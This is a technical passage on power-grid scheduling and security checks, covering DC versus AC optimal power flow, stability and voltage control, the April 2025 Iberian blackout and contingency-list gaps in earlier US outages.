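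| French grid, after AC power flow (per unit, 1 = 100 MW) | Plain DC | DC with loss factors |
|---|---|---|
| Voltages outside their limits | 413 | 404 |
| Largest voltage violation | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Overloaded lines | 10 | 9 |
| Largest overload | 18.37 | 0.21 |
| Balancing plant above its maximum by | 14.95 | 1.19 |

The two largest numbers are partly an artefact of the method. One plant had to supply the losses of an entire country, and the overloads were worst on the lines next to it. Correcting for losses almost removed both problems. It improved the voltages very little, as expected from the derivation, because a model with losses but no voltage variable still cannot test a voltage limit. But on one other grid, in a version of the problem with reserves and contingencies, the correction cut voltage violations from 73 to 16. The counts also cover only six of the ten grids, because Zhao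 and colleagues left out cases in which the power flow did not converge, and those may well include the worst ones.

Boateng and colleagues get a much better result by modelling the corrections more realistically. In their method, all plants share the losses in proportion to their spare capacity. Each plant holds its voltage steady until it reaches a reactive limit, then its reactive output stays at that limit and its voltage drifts. On a European test grid with 13,659 buses, a plain DC schedule with one balancing plant and no reactive limits led to 1,215 reactive violations, 19 voltage violations and 68 overloaded lines.

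Enforcing the reactive limits alone cleared the reactive violations, but voltage violations rose to 213 and overloads to 93. The shortage of reactive power remained but was now counted under a different type of violation. When the plants also shared the losses, all the counts fell to zero. The same happened on the three smaller grids for which Boateng and colleagues give counts. They report only cases that converged. Under heavily stressed loads, their method reduced violations by a factor of three to five but did not eliminate them.

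Many DC schedules can be repaired. In *Quantifying the Cost of Restoring AC Feasibility*, Johnson and Shin (2026) measured how much repair they need. They looked for the smallest set of plants whose outputs must change for a DC solution to satisfy all the AC limits, and for the cheapest way of changing them. Across a standard library of test grids, these plants made up 15.6% of generating capacity on average, and the repaired schedules cost 1.10% more than schedules optimised under AC from the start. On one grid with 6,515 buses, 152 plants had to be allowed to change their output.

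These figures are closer to a best case than to a forecast, because Johnson and Shin let reactive power and voltages adjust freely and let an optimiser choose the repairs. A repair may also fail if the operator cannot adjust enough of the grid's settings. *A Bezier Curve Based Approach to the Convexification* (2025) tested a DC schedule on a 30-bus grid with fixed generator settings, and the AC simulation could meet the voltage and reactive power limits only by disconnecting 19.56 MW of demand.

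A schedule can pass the DC check and still be close to failing it. Chevalier and Wheeler (2025), in *Identifying the Smallest Adversarial Load Perturbations that Render DC-OPF Infeasible*, looked for the smallest change in demand that makes the DC limits impossible to meet, even if every running plant can move anywhere within its range. They measured the size of a change as the square root of the summed squares of the changes at each bus. On a 30-bus grid, that change was 0.12 per unit, or 12 MW on a 100 MW base. On a 57-bus grid it was 0.23, made up of slight increases at some buses and slight decreases at others. These are worst-case combinations that a forecast error would rarely match, and the test does not cover AC power flow. But a schedule this close to infeasibility in the DC model has little room for the effects that the model omits.

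### Loss factors, proxy limits and the follow-up study

Engineers know all this, and they surround the DC model with patches. The commonest patch is the *loss factor*. The loss on a line carrying power p is roughly rp², which is a curve, so the model replaces it with the tangent at some reference flow p₀:

rp₀² + 2rp₀(p − p₀)

The tangent understates the loss by r(p − p₀)², so it is accurate only near the reference flow p₀. With r = 0.02 and p₀ = 0.5, the true loss at p = 1 is 0.02, but the tangent gives 0.015. If the flow reverses to p = −0.5, the tangent gives a loss of −0.015, which would mean the line generates power.

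Real-time dispatch has a good reference, since the grid was in a very similar state five minutes ago. But a day-ahead schedule has to cover many hours, and switching plants on and off can change the flows greatly. Zhao and colleagues make this point, and they also found the opposite failure, false rejection. When they raised demand by up to 10% on a model of the grid around Lyon, the version with loss factors calculated overloads on lines that were within their limits under AC. Avoiding these false overloads and paying penalties for them pushed the cost to more than 12% above the AC solution. The false overloads persisted even when the reference was the AC solution itself.

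A better loss model is still worth having. *Improving Operational Feasibility in Large-Scale Power System Planning* (2026) recommends DC with losses as the default and advises against the lossless version. It also notes that earlier research found reactive constraints essential for AC feasibility. *AC-Network-Informed DC Optimal Power Flow for Electricity Markets* (2024) instead tunes the DC model's parameters to imitate AC behaviour, which brought schedules closer to feasibility on three test systems.

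Voltage needs a different fix because the DC model has no voltage variable. Engineers instead limit a quantity the model does include, usually the total active power flowing over a group of lines into an area. They calculate beforehand how much power the area can import before its voltage drops too far, and give the solver that number as if it were a heat limit. On the two-bus line, replacing the limit of 1.6 with 0.48 would keep the voltage at or above 0.95, and the DC check would correctly reject the three larger loads.

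However, the limit of 0.48 is right only for the conditions used to calculate it. If customers' reactive demand rises from a third of their active demand to a half, the safe limit falls to 0.35. A load of 0.48 still passes the check, but the voltage is then 0.93. If the line is a pair of lines and one is out for maintenance, X doubles and the safe limit halves to 0.24. If a local source covers all of the customers' reactive demand, the safe limit rises to 1.19, and the proxy rejects a wide range of good schedules. Engineers can calculate separate limits for separate conditions, but they have to foresee each condition, so they usually set the limit low. According to *GO Competition Challenge 3* (2024), an analysis of a grid optimisation contest, AC modelling would allow less conservative line limits and therefore more efficient schedules.

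The remaining safeguard is the AC study that engineers run on a finished schedule. If the schedule violates a limit, operators can adjust transformers, switch lines, bring in power from neighbouring areas, or solve the DC problem again with tighter limits, as *Bus Type Switching to Reduce Bound Violations in AC Power Flow* (2025) describes.

This study is the only patch that checks voltages directly, and it would have caught three of the four loads on the two-bus line. But it covers only the hours and equipment failures that engineers choose to study. Its most alarming result, the power-flow program failing to converge, is also ambiguous, because there may be no solution, as at a load of 1.5, or the numerical method may have missed one that exists. Engineers also run the study after the solver has chosen the plants, so they can only correct a schedule made without considering voltage.

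### Why operators keep the DC model

The strongest reason to use the DC approximation is speed. For real-time dispatch on the French grid, Zhao and colleagues solved the DC version in 0.2 seconds and the AC version in 996 seconds, even though the AC version covered only one possible failure. The DC problem is also convex when the on/off decisions are fixed, so a solver can prove that its answer is the cheapest in the model. The usual AC solvers find a solution that is cheaper than nearby alternatives, but they can't prove that it is the cheapest overall.

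Speed is now a much weaker reason to use the DC approximation for dispatch. Johnson and Shin cite an AC optimal power flow on 78,484 buses that took about 16 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 390 on a conventional one, and they argue for running markets directly on the AC equations. Their results also weaken the case for methods between DC and full AC. Two popular convex approximations that include losses and reactive power led to smaller cost increases than DC but required moving slightly more generating capacity.

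For unit commitment, which involves on/off decisions, *Alternating Methods for Large-Scale AC Optimal Power Flow with Unit Commitment* found in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated an AC method that could handle industry-sized problems within realistic time limits. Johnson and Shin still called the problem open in November 2026. *Warm-Startable Progressive Integrality Outer-Inner Approximation for AC Unit Commitment with Conic Formulation* describes DC as the industry standard for this reason. Baker thinks DC has become hard to defend for ordinary dispatch, but allows that problems with on/off decisions or many contingencies may be different.

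Operators seem to have a good reason to use the DC approximation when deciding which plants to switch on, and a weakening one when deciding how much those plants produce. Unfortunately, the decision about which plants to switch on is harder to correct.

### A plant that is off cannot help

A running plant can usually produce a little more or less than scheduled, which is enough to deal with losses. Crozier (2025), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness*, says losses typically cause errors of less than 5%. Voltage limits are a bigger problem because they can sharply reduce how much power a part of the network can carry. There may then be no set of outputs that works with the plants and lines that are switched on.

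The two-bus line shows why. At a load of 1.2, the voltage at the customers' end is 0.80. The far plant already produces exactly the active power the customers use, so scheduling more output from it would not help. Raising the plant's voltage to 1.05 raises the customers' voltage only to 0.88. A second plant at the customers' end could supply the 0.4 of reactive power they need and bring their voltage to about 0.95, even if it added no active power. But that plant has to be running, and many large plants take hours to start. The operator must therefore commit them well in advance, using a model that does not include voltages.

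Crozier tested what happens when a DC model is used for such decisions, mostly for switching lines. In 13 scenarios on grids of 73 and 617 buses, a solver used DC power flow to choose which lines to disconnect. Crozier then fixed those choices and let an AC solver adjust the output of every plant and the demand of every flexible customer within their limits. The AC solver found no feasible solution in any of the 13 scenarios. The scenarios were included because DC was already failing on them, so the result does not show how often DC-based choices fail in general.

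In the second half of the experiment, Crozier searched for other line choices with the same DC cost. In every scenario, at least eight of these worked under AC, but the DC objective did not rank them above the original choices because their costs were equal.

A smaller test on unit commitment, for one hour on the 73-bus grid, went better, as the plants chosen under DC also worked under AC. Crozier also generated 55 schedules whose DC costs were within either $100 or $10,000 of the optimum, and 12 of them did not work under AC. A solver with a loose enough tolerance could return one of those 12. Crozier expects a smaller share of schedules to work over several hours, when limits on how fast plants can change output also apply.

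Leaving out losses can lead to a similar mistake. Zhao and colleagues warn that a model without them schedules too little generation and may therefore commit too few plants. The repairs that Johnson and Shin priced at 1.10% would not help, because they only change the output of plants that are already on.

When the proposer is a classifier trained on schedules from a DC solver, it will learn to leave off the same plants as the solver, including any whose main value is supporting voltage. If it fixes such a plant as off before the AC check, the check can reject the schedule but cannot switch the plant back on.

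## Stability, voltage control and protection beyond a steady-state check

Replacing DC power flow with the full AC equations restores voltages, reactive power and losses but still leaves out time. A schedule passes an AC check if a balanced state exists that breaks no limit. This tests *steady-state security*. *Dynamic security* also requires that the grid can reach that state after a disturbance and stay there, which depends on how rotors, voltage regulators and protective relays behave over the next few seconds. The power-flow equations don't describe that behavior.

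### An operating point the grid cannot reach

Suppose a plant sends 0.9 of active power to a large grid over two identical lines, on the per-unit scale used earlier. Each line has a reactance of 1 and a limit of 1.5, and the voltage is 1 at both ends. With both lines in service, 0.9 = 2 sin δ, so the angle δ between the plant and the grid is 27 degrees. If one line trips, the equation becomes 0.9 = sin δ, which has a solution at 64 degrees. That state breaks no voltage or line limit, so the schedule passes an N-1 check that uses the exact AC equations.

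But δ is also the position of the plant's rotor relative to the rotation of the grid, and a heavy rotor can't jump from 27 degrees to 64. It moves according to the *swing equation*:

(2H/ω₀) d²δ/dt² = P_m − P_e

Here P_m is the mechanical power from the turbine, P_e is the electrical power the grid takes, and ω₀ is the normal speed in radians per second. H is the *inertia constant*, the number of seconds the rotor's stored energy could supply the plant's rated output.

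Just after the trip, the angle is still 27 degrees, so the remaining line carries only 0.45 while the turbine supplies 0.9. The rotor speeds up and swings past 64 degrees. Between 64 and 116 degrees, the line carries more than 0.9, which slows the rotor. Beyond 116 degrees, sin δ is below 0.9 again, so the slowing ends.

Multiplying the swing equation by dδ/dt and integrating shows whether the rotor stops in time. The energy it gains before 64 degrees is the integral of 0.9 − sin δ, which is 0.13. The grid can remove at most 0.06 between 64 and 116 degrees, so the rotor swings past 116 degrees and the plant *loses synchronism*: it no longer turns in step with the grid. At an output of 0.8, the rotor gains 0.10 and the grid can remove up to 0.17, so the plant can settle at 53 degrees. If we ignore friction and control action, the plant stays in step after the trip only at outputs below about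 0.85, whereas the steady-state check accepts anything up to 1.

### How fast frequency falls

When a grid loses a plant, the remaining rotors supply the missing power from their stored energy and slow down together. Since d²δ/dt² is 2π times the rate of change of frequency, adding up the swing equations for all the plants gives:

df/dt = −f₀ ΔP / (2E)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the lost power and E is the total energy stored in the rotors. Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, estimates this energy at 57,097 megawatt-seconds for mainland Spain on the day of the blackout. If Spain had been on its own and had lost a 1,000 MW reactor, the frequency would have started to fall at:

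50 × 1,000 / (2 × 57,097) ≈ 0.44 Hz per second

At that rate, the frequency falls from 50 Hz to 49 Hz in 2.3 seconds, and at 49 Hz Spain begins automatically disconnecting ordinary customers. To prevent that, other plants have to raise their output before then. With half as many rotors spinning, they would have half the time. In practice, the rest of continental Europe shares the loss as long as the lines through France stay connected.

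A power-flow program handles the same event by assigning the missing 1,000 MW to the balancing plants. Its answer is the same whether those plants take two seconds or twenty to respond. Unit commitment determines how many rotors are spinning, and therefore how much time the plants have to respond, but a steady-state verifier doesn't calculate that time.

Operators can add a minimum for inertia, as they do for other missing quantities, but a grid can meet that minimum overall while one area falls short. Rouco reports that ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, recommends at least 2 seconds of inertia, measured as stored energy relative to demand. Mainland Spain had 2.31 seconds overall, but its southern area had 1.30.

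### Oscillations, and the outage of August 1996

Rotors connected by lines behave like weights connected by springs, and after a disturbance they swing against each other. The *damping ratio* ζ measures how quickly the swings die away. Each swing is e^(−2πζ/√(1−ζ²)) times the size of the one before, or 73% as large at a damping ratio of 5% and 94% as large at 1%. If the ratio is negative, the swings grow.

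In Europe's best-known oscillation, Spain and Portugal swing against the eastern end of the grid about once every five seconds. The swings take 11 seconds to halve in size at 5% damping and 55 seconds at 1%. An AC power flow describes only the point around which the grid swings, so its result is the same at either damping level, and even if the swings grow.

Engineers study this with dynamic simulations, but these can also give the wrong answer if their models misrepresent how equipment behaves. On 10 August 1996, growing oscillations broke the grid of western North America into four islands and cut off about 7.5 million customers. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, simulated the event with the models planners were using at the time, and the oscillations died away. To reproduce the real ones, they had to correct how the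 models represented plant controls, a direct-current link and customers' demand.

### Voltage control over seconds, and the relays

The voltage problems so far have been low voltages caused by too little reactive power. Too much reactive power raises voltage. High-voltage lines both produce and absorb reactive power, and they absorb more as they carry more active power. Lightly loaded lines therefore tend to produce a surplus, which raises the voltage unless something else absorbs it.

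Methods of voltage control differ greatly in speed. A conventional plant with an automatic regulator can respond within seconds. A *shunt reactor*, a large coil that absorbs reactive power, helps only after an operator or automatic control switches it on. Many transformers can adjust their voltage ratio by changing *taps*. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) gives a typical delay of 10 to 60 seconds before the first tap change. A power-flow program does not model these differences in speed. Wherever a plant controls the voltage, the program usually sets the voltage to its target and calculates the reactive power required, up to the plant's limit. It therefore assumes that the plant has already responded correctly.

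Some plants don't respond to voltage. A plant with a *fixed power factor* absorbs reactive power in constant proportion to its active output. For example, a solar farm might be on a line with a reactance of 0.25, with the voltage at the far end held at 1.05. When the farm sends out 1.0 of active power and absorbs 0.2 of reactive power, its voltage is 0.97. If its output halves, its absorption halves too, and the voltage rises to 1.02. If it trips, the voltage rises to 1.05. Most of the rise comes from the lost absorption and the rest from the unloaded line.

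A *protective relay* disconnects equipment when a measurement crosses a threshold, usually after a set delay. It responds to the voltage where it is installed, which may not be the voltage the grid operator monitors. According to EPRI, many renewable plants in Spain connect to the 400 kV grid through a shared 220 kV substation and a transformer. Suppose the transformer's taps are set to give 230 kV on the plants' side when the grid is at a low 390 kV. If the grid rises to 418 kV before the taps move, the plants' side rises to 246.5 kV, above that network's 245 kV limit. A verifier that models only the 400 kV side would find no violation, but a relay could disconnect every plant behind the transformer.

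### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) calls it the most severe blackout in Europe for over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

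Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), an account of the panel's earlier factual report, says that the regional coordination centres, which check national operators' plans against one another, found no N-1 violations during planning and judged the Iberian grid secure.

Red Eléctrica, which operates the Spanish grid, also plans for voltage separately. According to its report *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the company works out how many conventional plants must run each day to control voltage and adds any that the market has not scheduled. On the evening of 27 April, one of these plants, in Andalusia, became unavailable. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) reports that another plant replaced it overnight. In the morning, Red Eléctrica ran security assessments and concluded that no replacement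 was needed for the rest of the day. EPRI reports that this left fewer large voltage-controlling plants running than at any other time recorded in 2025.

Voltages began to vary noticeably at about 10:30. Around 11:00 they rose by about 30 kV within five minutes at some substations, and two railway transformers disconnected. At 12:03 an oscillation of about 0.6 cycles per second began, and it lasted nearly five minutes. Red Eléctrica traced it to a probable control fault at one solar plant in Badajoz, in the south-west. At 12:19 the slower continental oscillation began and lasted about three minutes.

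Under an agreed procedure, operators in Spain and France reconnected lines, cut exports from Spain, and set the direct-current link to France to a constant 1,000 MW. These steps reduced the load on lines, which raised the voltage. The operators had also switched off shunt reactors because the oscillations had pulled voltages down. The export cuts fell mainly on southern solar plants with fixed power factors, so those plants also absorbed less reactive power.

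Red Eléctrica then decided to start a gas plant in Andalusia to help control voltage. The plant needed an hour and a half to start and was due to reach its minimum output at 14:00. EPRI asks why operators didn't use hydroelectric plants, which start much faster, and notes that the public reports don't discuss this question.

At 12:30, voltages on the 400 kV network were still within Spain's limits. The table takes times and generation losses from the panel, and voltages and frequencies from both the panel and Red Eléctrica.

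| Time | Event | State of the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, and 355 MW of generation is lost | 418 kV before, 424 kV after |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations in Badajoz trip, 727 MW | 430 to 434 kV at the last reading |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, 928 MW | Voltage rises further |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe | Frequency falls |
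| 12:33:21 | The AC lines to France disconnect | 48.46 Hz |
| 12:33:24 | The system collapses | The direct-current link stops exporting |

In the minute before the first trip, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, according to Power Magazine, and small wind and solar units by another 208 MW. Some rooftop solar systems probably disconnected too. Including these reductions, Spain lost more than 2.5 GW in 78 seconds.

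### How each trip caused the next

The transformer near Granada had been absorbing 165 MVAr while delivering 355 MW. Its loss left that reactive power on the grid and raised the voltage. Much of the southern plants' output had flowed north, so losing them reduced the load on long lines. These are the two effects in the solar farm example, and in Spain they spread across the grid. Red Eléctrica describes the same mechanism for each later group of trips. As voltages rose at the plants still connected, their relays began to disconnect them.

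The automatic defences then pushed the voltage higher. As the system lost generation, its frequency fell, and at 49.5 Hz it began disconnecting pumps at hydroelectric plants and later other customers. Disconnecting demand is the right response to a shortage of active power, but customers and loaded lines also absorb reactive power, so the disconnections also raised the voltage. At one substation, it exceeded 480 kV before the final collapse.

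The total loss of generation was not unusually large. Rouco cites a Spanish operating procedure that requires the grid to withstand losing 3,000 MW after a short circuit, and the plants that tripped before the grid lost synchronism were producing less than that. A check that counted only megawatts would have shown enough margin, even though the grid ran out of ways to absorb reactive power.

Red Eléctrica argues that the event went far beyond N-1, and it numbers the successive failures up to N-12. The count includes equipment losses, but also the failure of conventional plants to absorb enough reactive power and the operators' response to the oscillations. An N-1 check assumes that everything except the lost element behaves as modelled. In Spain, that assumption had failed before the first trip, and each trip then helped to cause others. Counting the failures as independent makes the event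 look less likely than it was.

The 19 seconds after the Granada trip show how little an N-1 check could have revealed. The grid had lost one transformer and the generation behind it, and the voltage nearby had settled at 424 kV, below the Spanish limit of 435 kV. Red Eléctrica describes the voltage at the Badajoz substation as nearly steady during this time, and the last readings there before the second trip were also below the limit. An AC power flow that tested the loss of this transformer could have found this state and classed it as acceptable, even though the plants' own relays then ended it.

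The overvoltage in Spain didn't meet the official definition of a voltage violation. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces the final report's classification of the incident. Spanish voltages stayed above 110% of nominal for 16 seconds, but the European method counts a violation only after 30 seconds. The oscillations before the blackout didn't breach any of the method's criteria either.

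### What the daily checks assumed

Red Eléctrica says that in its calculations for 28 April, as on any other day, it assumed that all plants met their obligations. So its check showed only that the schedule would provide enough voltage control if the plants met those obligations.

For conventional plants, this meant adjusting their reactive power to hold the local voltage at a target. Red Eléctrica says most of them did not absorb as much reactive power as they should have, including the plant mainly responsible for voltage in the south. The panel also found that some plants did not follow the requirements, though it says some may have had exemptions.

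Renewable plants had to keep a set ratio of reactive to active power, but Red Eléctrica found that they failed to do so in about 22% of cases, mostly at low output. The plants also had to stay connected up to specified voltages, but the panel found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or didn't suit the system's needs.

Operators had limited means of noticing any of this. According to pv magazine, the panel found that they had no real-time display of the difference between the reactive power the system required and what generators supplied. Red Eléctrica also doesn't monitor solar installations below 1 MW. Earlier, at about 12:22, demand on the transmission grid had risen unexpectedly by some 845 MW, and the company attributes nearly 700 MW of this to lost output from those installations.

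The network had also changed. According to Rouco, Red Eléctrica connected 11 lines between 12:00 and 12:30 to damp the oscillations. EPRI warns that connecting more lines than the day-ahead study assumed can change voltages significantly unless something absorbs the extra reactive power. The investigation reports reviewed by EPRI don't list the lines the study assumed would be in service, so we cannot tell how much the real network differed from the one Red Eléctrica checked.

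### Missing physics, broken rules and loose limits

The blackout is often and correctly described as a failure of voltage control, but that description covers three problems that would each need a different repair.

Any steady-state model leaves out some of what mattered, including the delay before a transformer changes its taps, the speed at which solar plants change output, the chain of relay trips, and the time operators need to switch a reactor. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E. The rest was available but had to be switched manually, and operators had no time to do it. A power-flow program that treats a reactor as available would count it as already working. Stricter enforcement of the rules would not remove these gaps in the model.

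Other failures involved broken rules. The Granada transformer tripped when the grid side was at 418 kV, well inside the range in which the plants behind it had to stay connected. Red Eléctrica suspects that the transformer's taps were still set for the earlier low voltages, which made the voltage on the plants' side too high. EPRI also thinks the rapid voltage rise on the grid side was the most likely reason, but it warns that high-resolution measurements are missing for many of the devices that tripped early and that some of the evidence conflicts. The verifier's assumption about these plants reasonably described what they were supposed to do, but they behaved differently.

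The limits were also too loose, which makes them part of the requirement gap. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, while Portugal and most of Europe used 420 kV. Accounts differ on what the Spanish limit meant. EPRI says the regulator interpreted it as permitting continuous operation up to 435 kV, while the panel says such values may occur on occasion. Power Magazine reports that plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. So a grid operating legally at 435 kV had a margin of 5 kV or none before plants were free to disconnect. The Granada trip alone raised the nearby voltage by about 6 kV, more than either margin.

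The rule for conventional plants had a similar gap. EPRI explains that a plant complied if it met the requirement in 75% of the five-minute samples in each hour. It could therefore miss three of the 12 samples, or 15 minutes. The cascade took less than a minute and a half, so a plant could have contributed nothing throughout it and still have complied for the hour. The panel adds that the rules didn't specify how quickly plants should respond and imposed no financial penalty for falling short.

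Renewable plants in Spain also had to keep a fixed power factor, so a solar plant that absorbed less reactive power as its output fell was following the rule, even when voltage was rising. EPRI calls this arrangement almost unique among grids with many renewable plants. It could still have worked if Spain had obtained enough fast voltage control from other sources, so the rule was dangerous mainly because few conventional plants were running.

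Checking that voltage is within limits also doesn't show how fast it is changing. On 22 April, voltages in the south-west rose by about 20 kV in less than two minutes and exceeded 440 kV at some points. Two days later they fell by a similar amount. EPRI found no comprehensive public report on either event. Rouco shows that a measure based on the rate of change flags both days and the morning of 28 April, when voltages were mostly within their limits.

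### The dispute over the causes

Red Eléctrica puts most of the blame on the plants. Its report *Incidente 28 abril 2025* (2025) presents a simulation in which the conventional plants absorb reactive power as required. The plants that tripped incorrectly still trip, but the cascade stops there and Spain stays connected to France. If the simulation is right, the schedule was adequate and the plants failed to deliver it.

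The owners of conventional plants paid for much of the opposing analysis. Endesa and Iberdrola, two large Spanish electricity companies, commissioned Rouco and colleagues at Comillas university. Their simulations estimate how much renewable generation the south could lose before voltages became uncontrollable. At one substation near Seville, the margin was 1,268 MW. It would have been 2,758 MW with the five gas plants that ran in Andalusia two days later, or 2,964 MW if Red Eléctrica had reversed the line and reactor switching it carried out after 12:00. The first two large trips disconnected 1,082 MW and the third brought the total to 2,010 MW, so on these figures either change might have stopped the cascade. Rouco concludes that a lack of conventional plants in the south and centre caused the blackout.

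Iberdrola and Endesa also sponsored EPRI's review and supplied much of its data. EPRI says it doesn't assign blame, but its observations mostly concern the operator's side: too few voltage-controlling plants, more than a hundred manual switching actions in one morning, and no replacement for a scheduled plant that became unavailable. It treats the plants' failure to absorb reactive power as disputed. The review also relied on the panel's factual report of October 2025, which didn't analyze causes.

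EPRI estimates that damping was close to zero during the oscillations and takes this as a sign that the operators' countermeasures were relatively ineffective. Rouco puts damping at 1%, while Red Eléctrica says that damping of the slow oscillation fell from 20% to 5%. But a faulty plant that keeps pushing the grid at a steady rhythm can produce a forced oscillation that neither grows nor shrinks, and a damping estimate made during it will be near zero even if the grid itself is well damped. The low figure is therefore stronger evidence about the slow oscillation at 12:19 than about the one at 12:03, which both Red Eléctrica and the panel consider forced.

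The expert panel is the best placed of the investigators, though it isn't a complete outsider. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, its members come from grid operators and regulators, including Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator CNMC, and its two leaders come from operators that the blackout did not affect. The panel had no mandate to assign liability. It found no single cause and criticised plants, operating practice and regulation. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, while more inertia would not have prevented the loss of synchronism. CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) maintains that Spain already had rules and mechanisms to secure supply, but CNMC was responsible for many of those rules.

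In all three sets of simulations, absorbing more reactive power would have stopped the cascade or at least left much more margin before it started. Red Eléctrica simulated the same plants absorbing more, Rouco and colleagues simulated more plants running, and the panel simulated larger reactive reserves. The people who commissioned the simulations still disagree, mostly about who should have provided the extra absorption. The panel's view that responsibility was shared fits the evidence best, because the plants' poor performance and the small number of them running each made the other more dangerous.

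Red Eléctrica's simulation is also evidence that dynamic checks alone would not solve the problem. In the simulation, which models the grid second by second, the grid survives when the plants obey the rules. If Red Eléctrica had run it the day before, on its usual assumption that every plant would comply, the schedule would have passed.

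## Failures missing from the contingency list

Like the N-1 check, dynamic simulations and AC power flows test only the failures that engineers put on a *contingency list*. Each entry names the equipment that fails, such as a line, a transformer or a generating unit.

### How a listed failure becomes a constraint

The triangle of three identical lines illustrates the steps. The plant at bus 1 still charges $20 per MWh and the plant at bus 2 charges $50, but customers at bus 3 now draw 90 MW. The cheapest schedule runs only the plant at bus 1 and costs $1,800 an hour. Line 1–3 then carries 60 MW, and lines 1–2 and 2–3 carry 30 MW each.

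Engineers write the list, which here has one entry for each line. A program then removes the lines one at a time and recalculates the flows on the others. Under DC power flow this takes a single multiplication for each surviving line:

f′ = f + d × f_lost

Here f is the flow on a surviving line before the failure, f′ is the flow afterwards, and f_lost is the flow the failed line was carrying. The factor d depends only on the layout of the network. If line 1–3 fails, all its power must flow through bus 2, so d is 1 for both remaining lines and each then carries 30 + 60 = 90 MW.

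Next, the program compares these flows with *emergency limits*, which are higher than normal limits because equipment can tolerate extra load for a short time. Suppose the emergency limit is 100 MW for the two lines into bus 3 and 60 MW for line 1–2. The 90 MW on line 1–2 is too much, so the program adds a constraint to the solver's problem:

(p₁ − p₂)/3 + (2p₁ + p₂)/3 ≤ 60

The left side simplifies to p₁, so the cheap plant can produce at most 60 MW. The solver takes the other 30 MW from the expensive plant, and the cost rises to $2,700 an hour. The program tests the new schedule against all three failures, finds no violation and stops. An AC version also compares voltages with emergency limits, but it needs a new power-flow solution for every entry in the contingency list.

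A pass therefore covers the listed events and the consequences the model calculates for them. A dangerous event missing from the list is a requirement gap, because the list is one of the written requirements. If the model omits effects that a listed event has on the real grid, that is a model gap.

### Why lists are short

A grid with 10,000 elements has 10,000 possible single failures, 49,995,000 pairs and about 167 billion triples. If each power flow calculation takes a hundredth of a second, checking the single failures takes 100 seconds, the pairs almost six days and the triples 53 years. Checking a day-ahead schedule means repeating these calculations for each of 24 hours.

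Computing time is less of an obstacle than it used to be, since a thousand processors could check the pairs in about eight minutes. Acting on the results would be harder. In the triangle, no schedule can withstand the loss of both lines into bus 3. On a real grid, protecting customers against every pair would take far more lines and running plants than they would want to pay for. Planners therefore add only the pairs they consider credible, such as two circuits on the same towers.

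Even a short list can take too long to study in full, so programs often rank the entries by a quick estimate of severity and examine only the worst. One simple estimate divides each line's flow by its limit, squares the result, and adds up the squares for all lines. Suppose one failure leaves a line at 110% of its limit and nine others at 20%, for a score of 1.57. Another leaves all ten lines at 60% and scores 3.6. The second failure ranks higher even though it overloads no lines, and the program may never examine the first, which does cause an overload.

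Engineers call this *masking*. Raising the fractions to the eighth power corrects the order in this example, with scores of 2.1 and 0.2. But an index based on DC flows still can't detect a voltage collapse. Running the full check on every entry removes the evaluation gap caused by screening, but it can't find a failure that isn't on the list.

### The network underneath, September 2011

On the afternoon of 8 September 2011, a single 500 kV line tripped during maintenance work in the south-western United States. Over the next 11 minutes, cascading outages cut off about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico, according to the *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012). NERC's *September 2011 Southwest Blackout Event* reports that all of San Diego lost power and that some customers waited up to 12 hours to get it back. NERC, the North American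 Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability standards that FERC approves.

Any contingency list would include the loss of a 500 kV line. In the blackout that Mirheydar (2012) describes in *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout*, the trouble came when the lost line's power shifted onto lower-voltage systems, where voltages fell and equipment overloaded. More lines and generators then tripped, and automatic schemes disconnected customers and split the grid.

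Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Release Report on the September 2011 Blackout* (2012) lists the causes the inquiry found. Grid companies had not consistently recognised that equipment below 100 kV could harm the main grid. Their next-day studies used outdated models of neighbouring networks, and they had not studied how their special protection schemes would interact.

The first of these mistakes can occur in the triangle. Suppose line 1–2 belongs to a neighbour and runs at a lower voltage, so the program calculates its flow but does not compare it with a limit. If line 1–3 fails while the cheap plant runs alone, the program finds 90 MW on line 2–3, below its 100 MW limit, and passes the schedule. On the real grid, line 1–2 overloads and trips, and the customers at bus 3 lose all their power because the other plant is off. Every line's failure was already on the contingency list,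 so lengthening the list would not have helped, but comparing the flow on line 1–2 with its limit would have.

The inquiry made 27 recommendations, according to *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response*, a page from WECC, the body responsible for reliability in western North America.

### One fault and many devices

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in California caused short circuits on several 500 kV lines. Relays cleared them normally, but almost 1,200 MW of solar generation was lost after the worst one. The solar farms' *inverters*, which convert the panels' direct current into alternating current, had reacted to the fault even though the farms were still connected to the grid. Investigators traced about 700 MW of the loss to inverters that misread a distorted voltage wave as a fall in frequency. Most of the other affected inverters were set to stop supplying current while the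 voltage was low.

In a similar event near Odessa, Texas, in May 2021, a fault at a gas plant cut solar output by about 1,100 MW, including at sites far from the fault. A contingency list could have contained the original fault in both cases, but an ordinary entry removes only the equipment that the grid's own breakers disconnect, not hundreds of inverters that share a setting.

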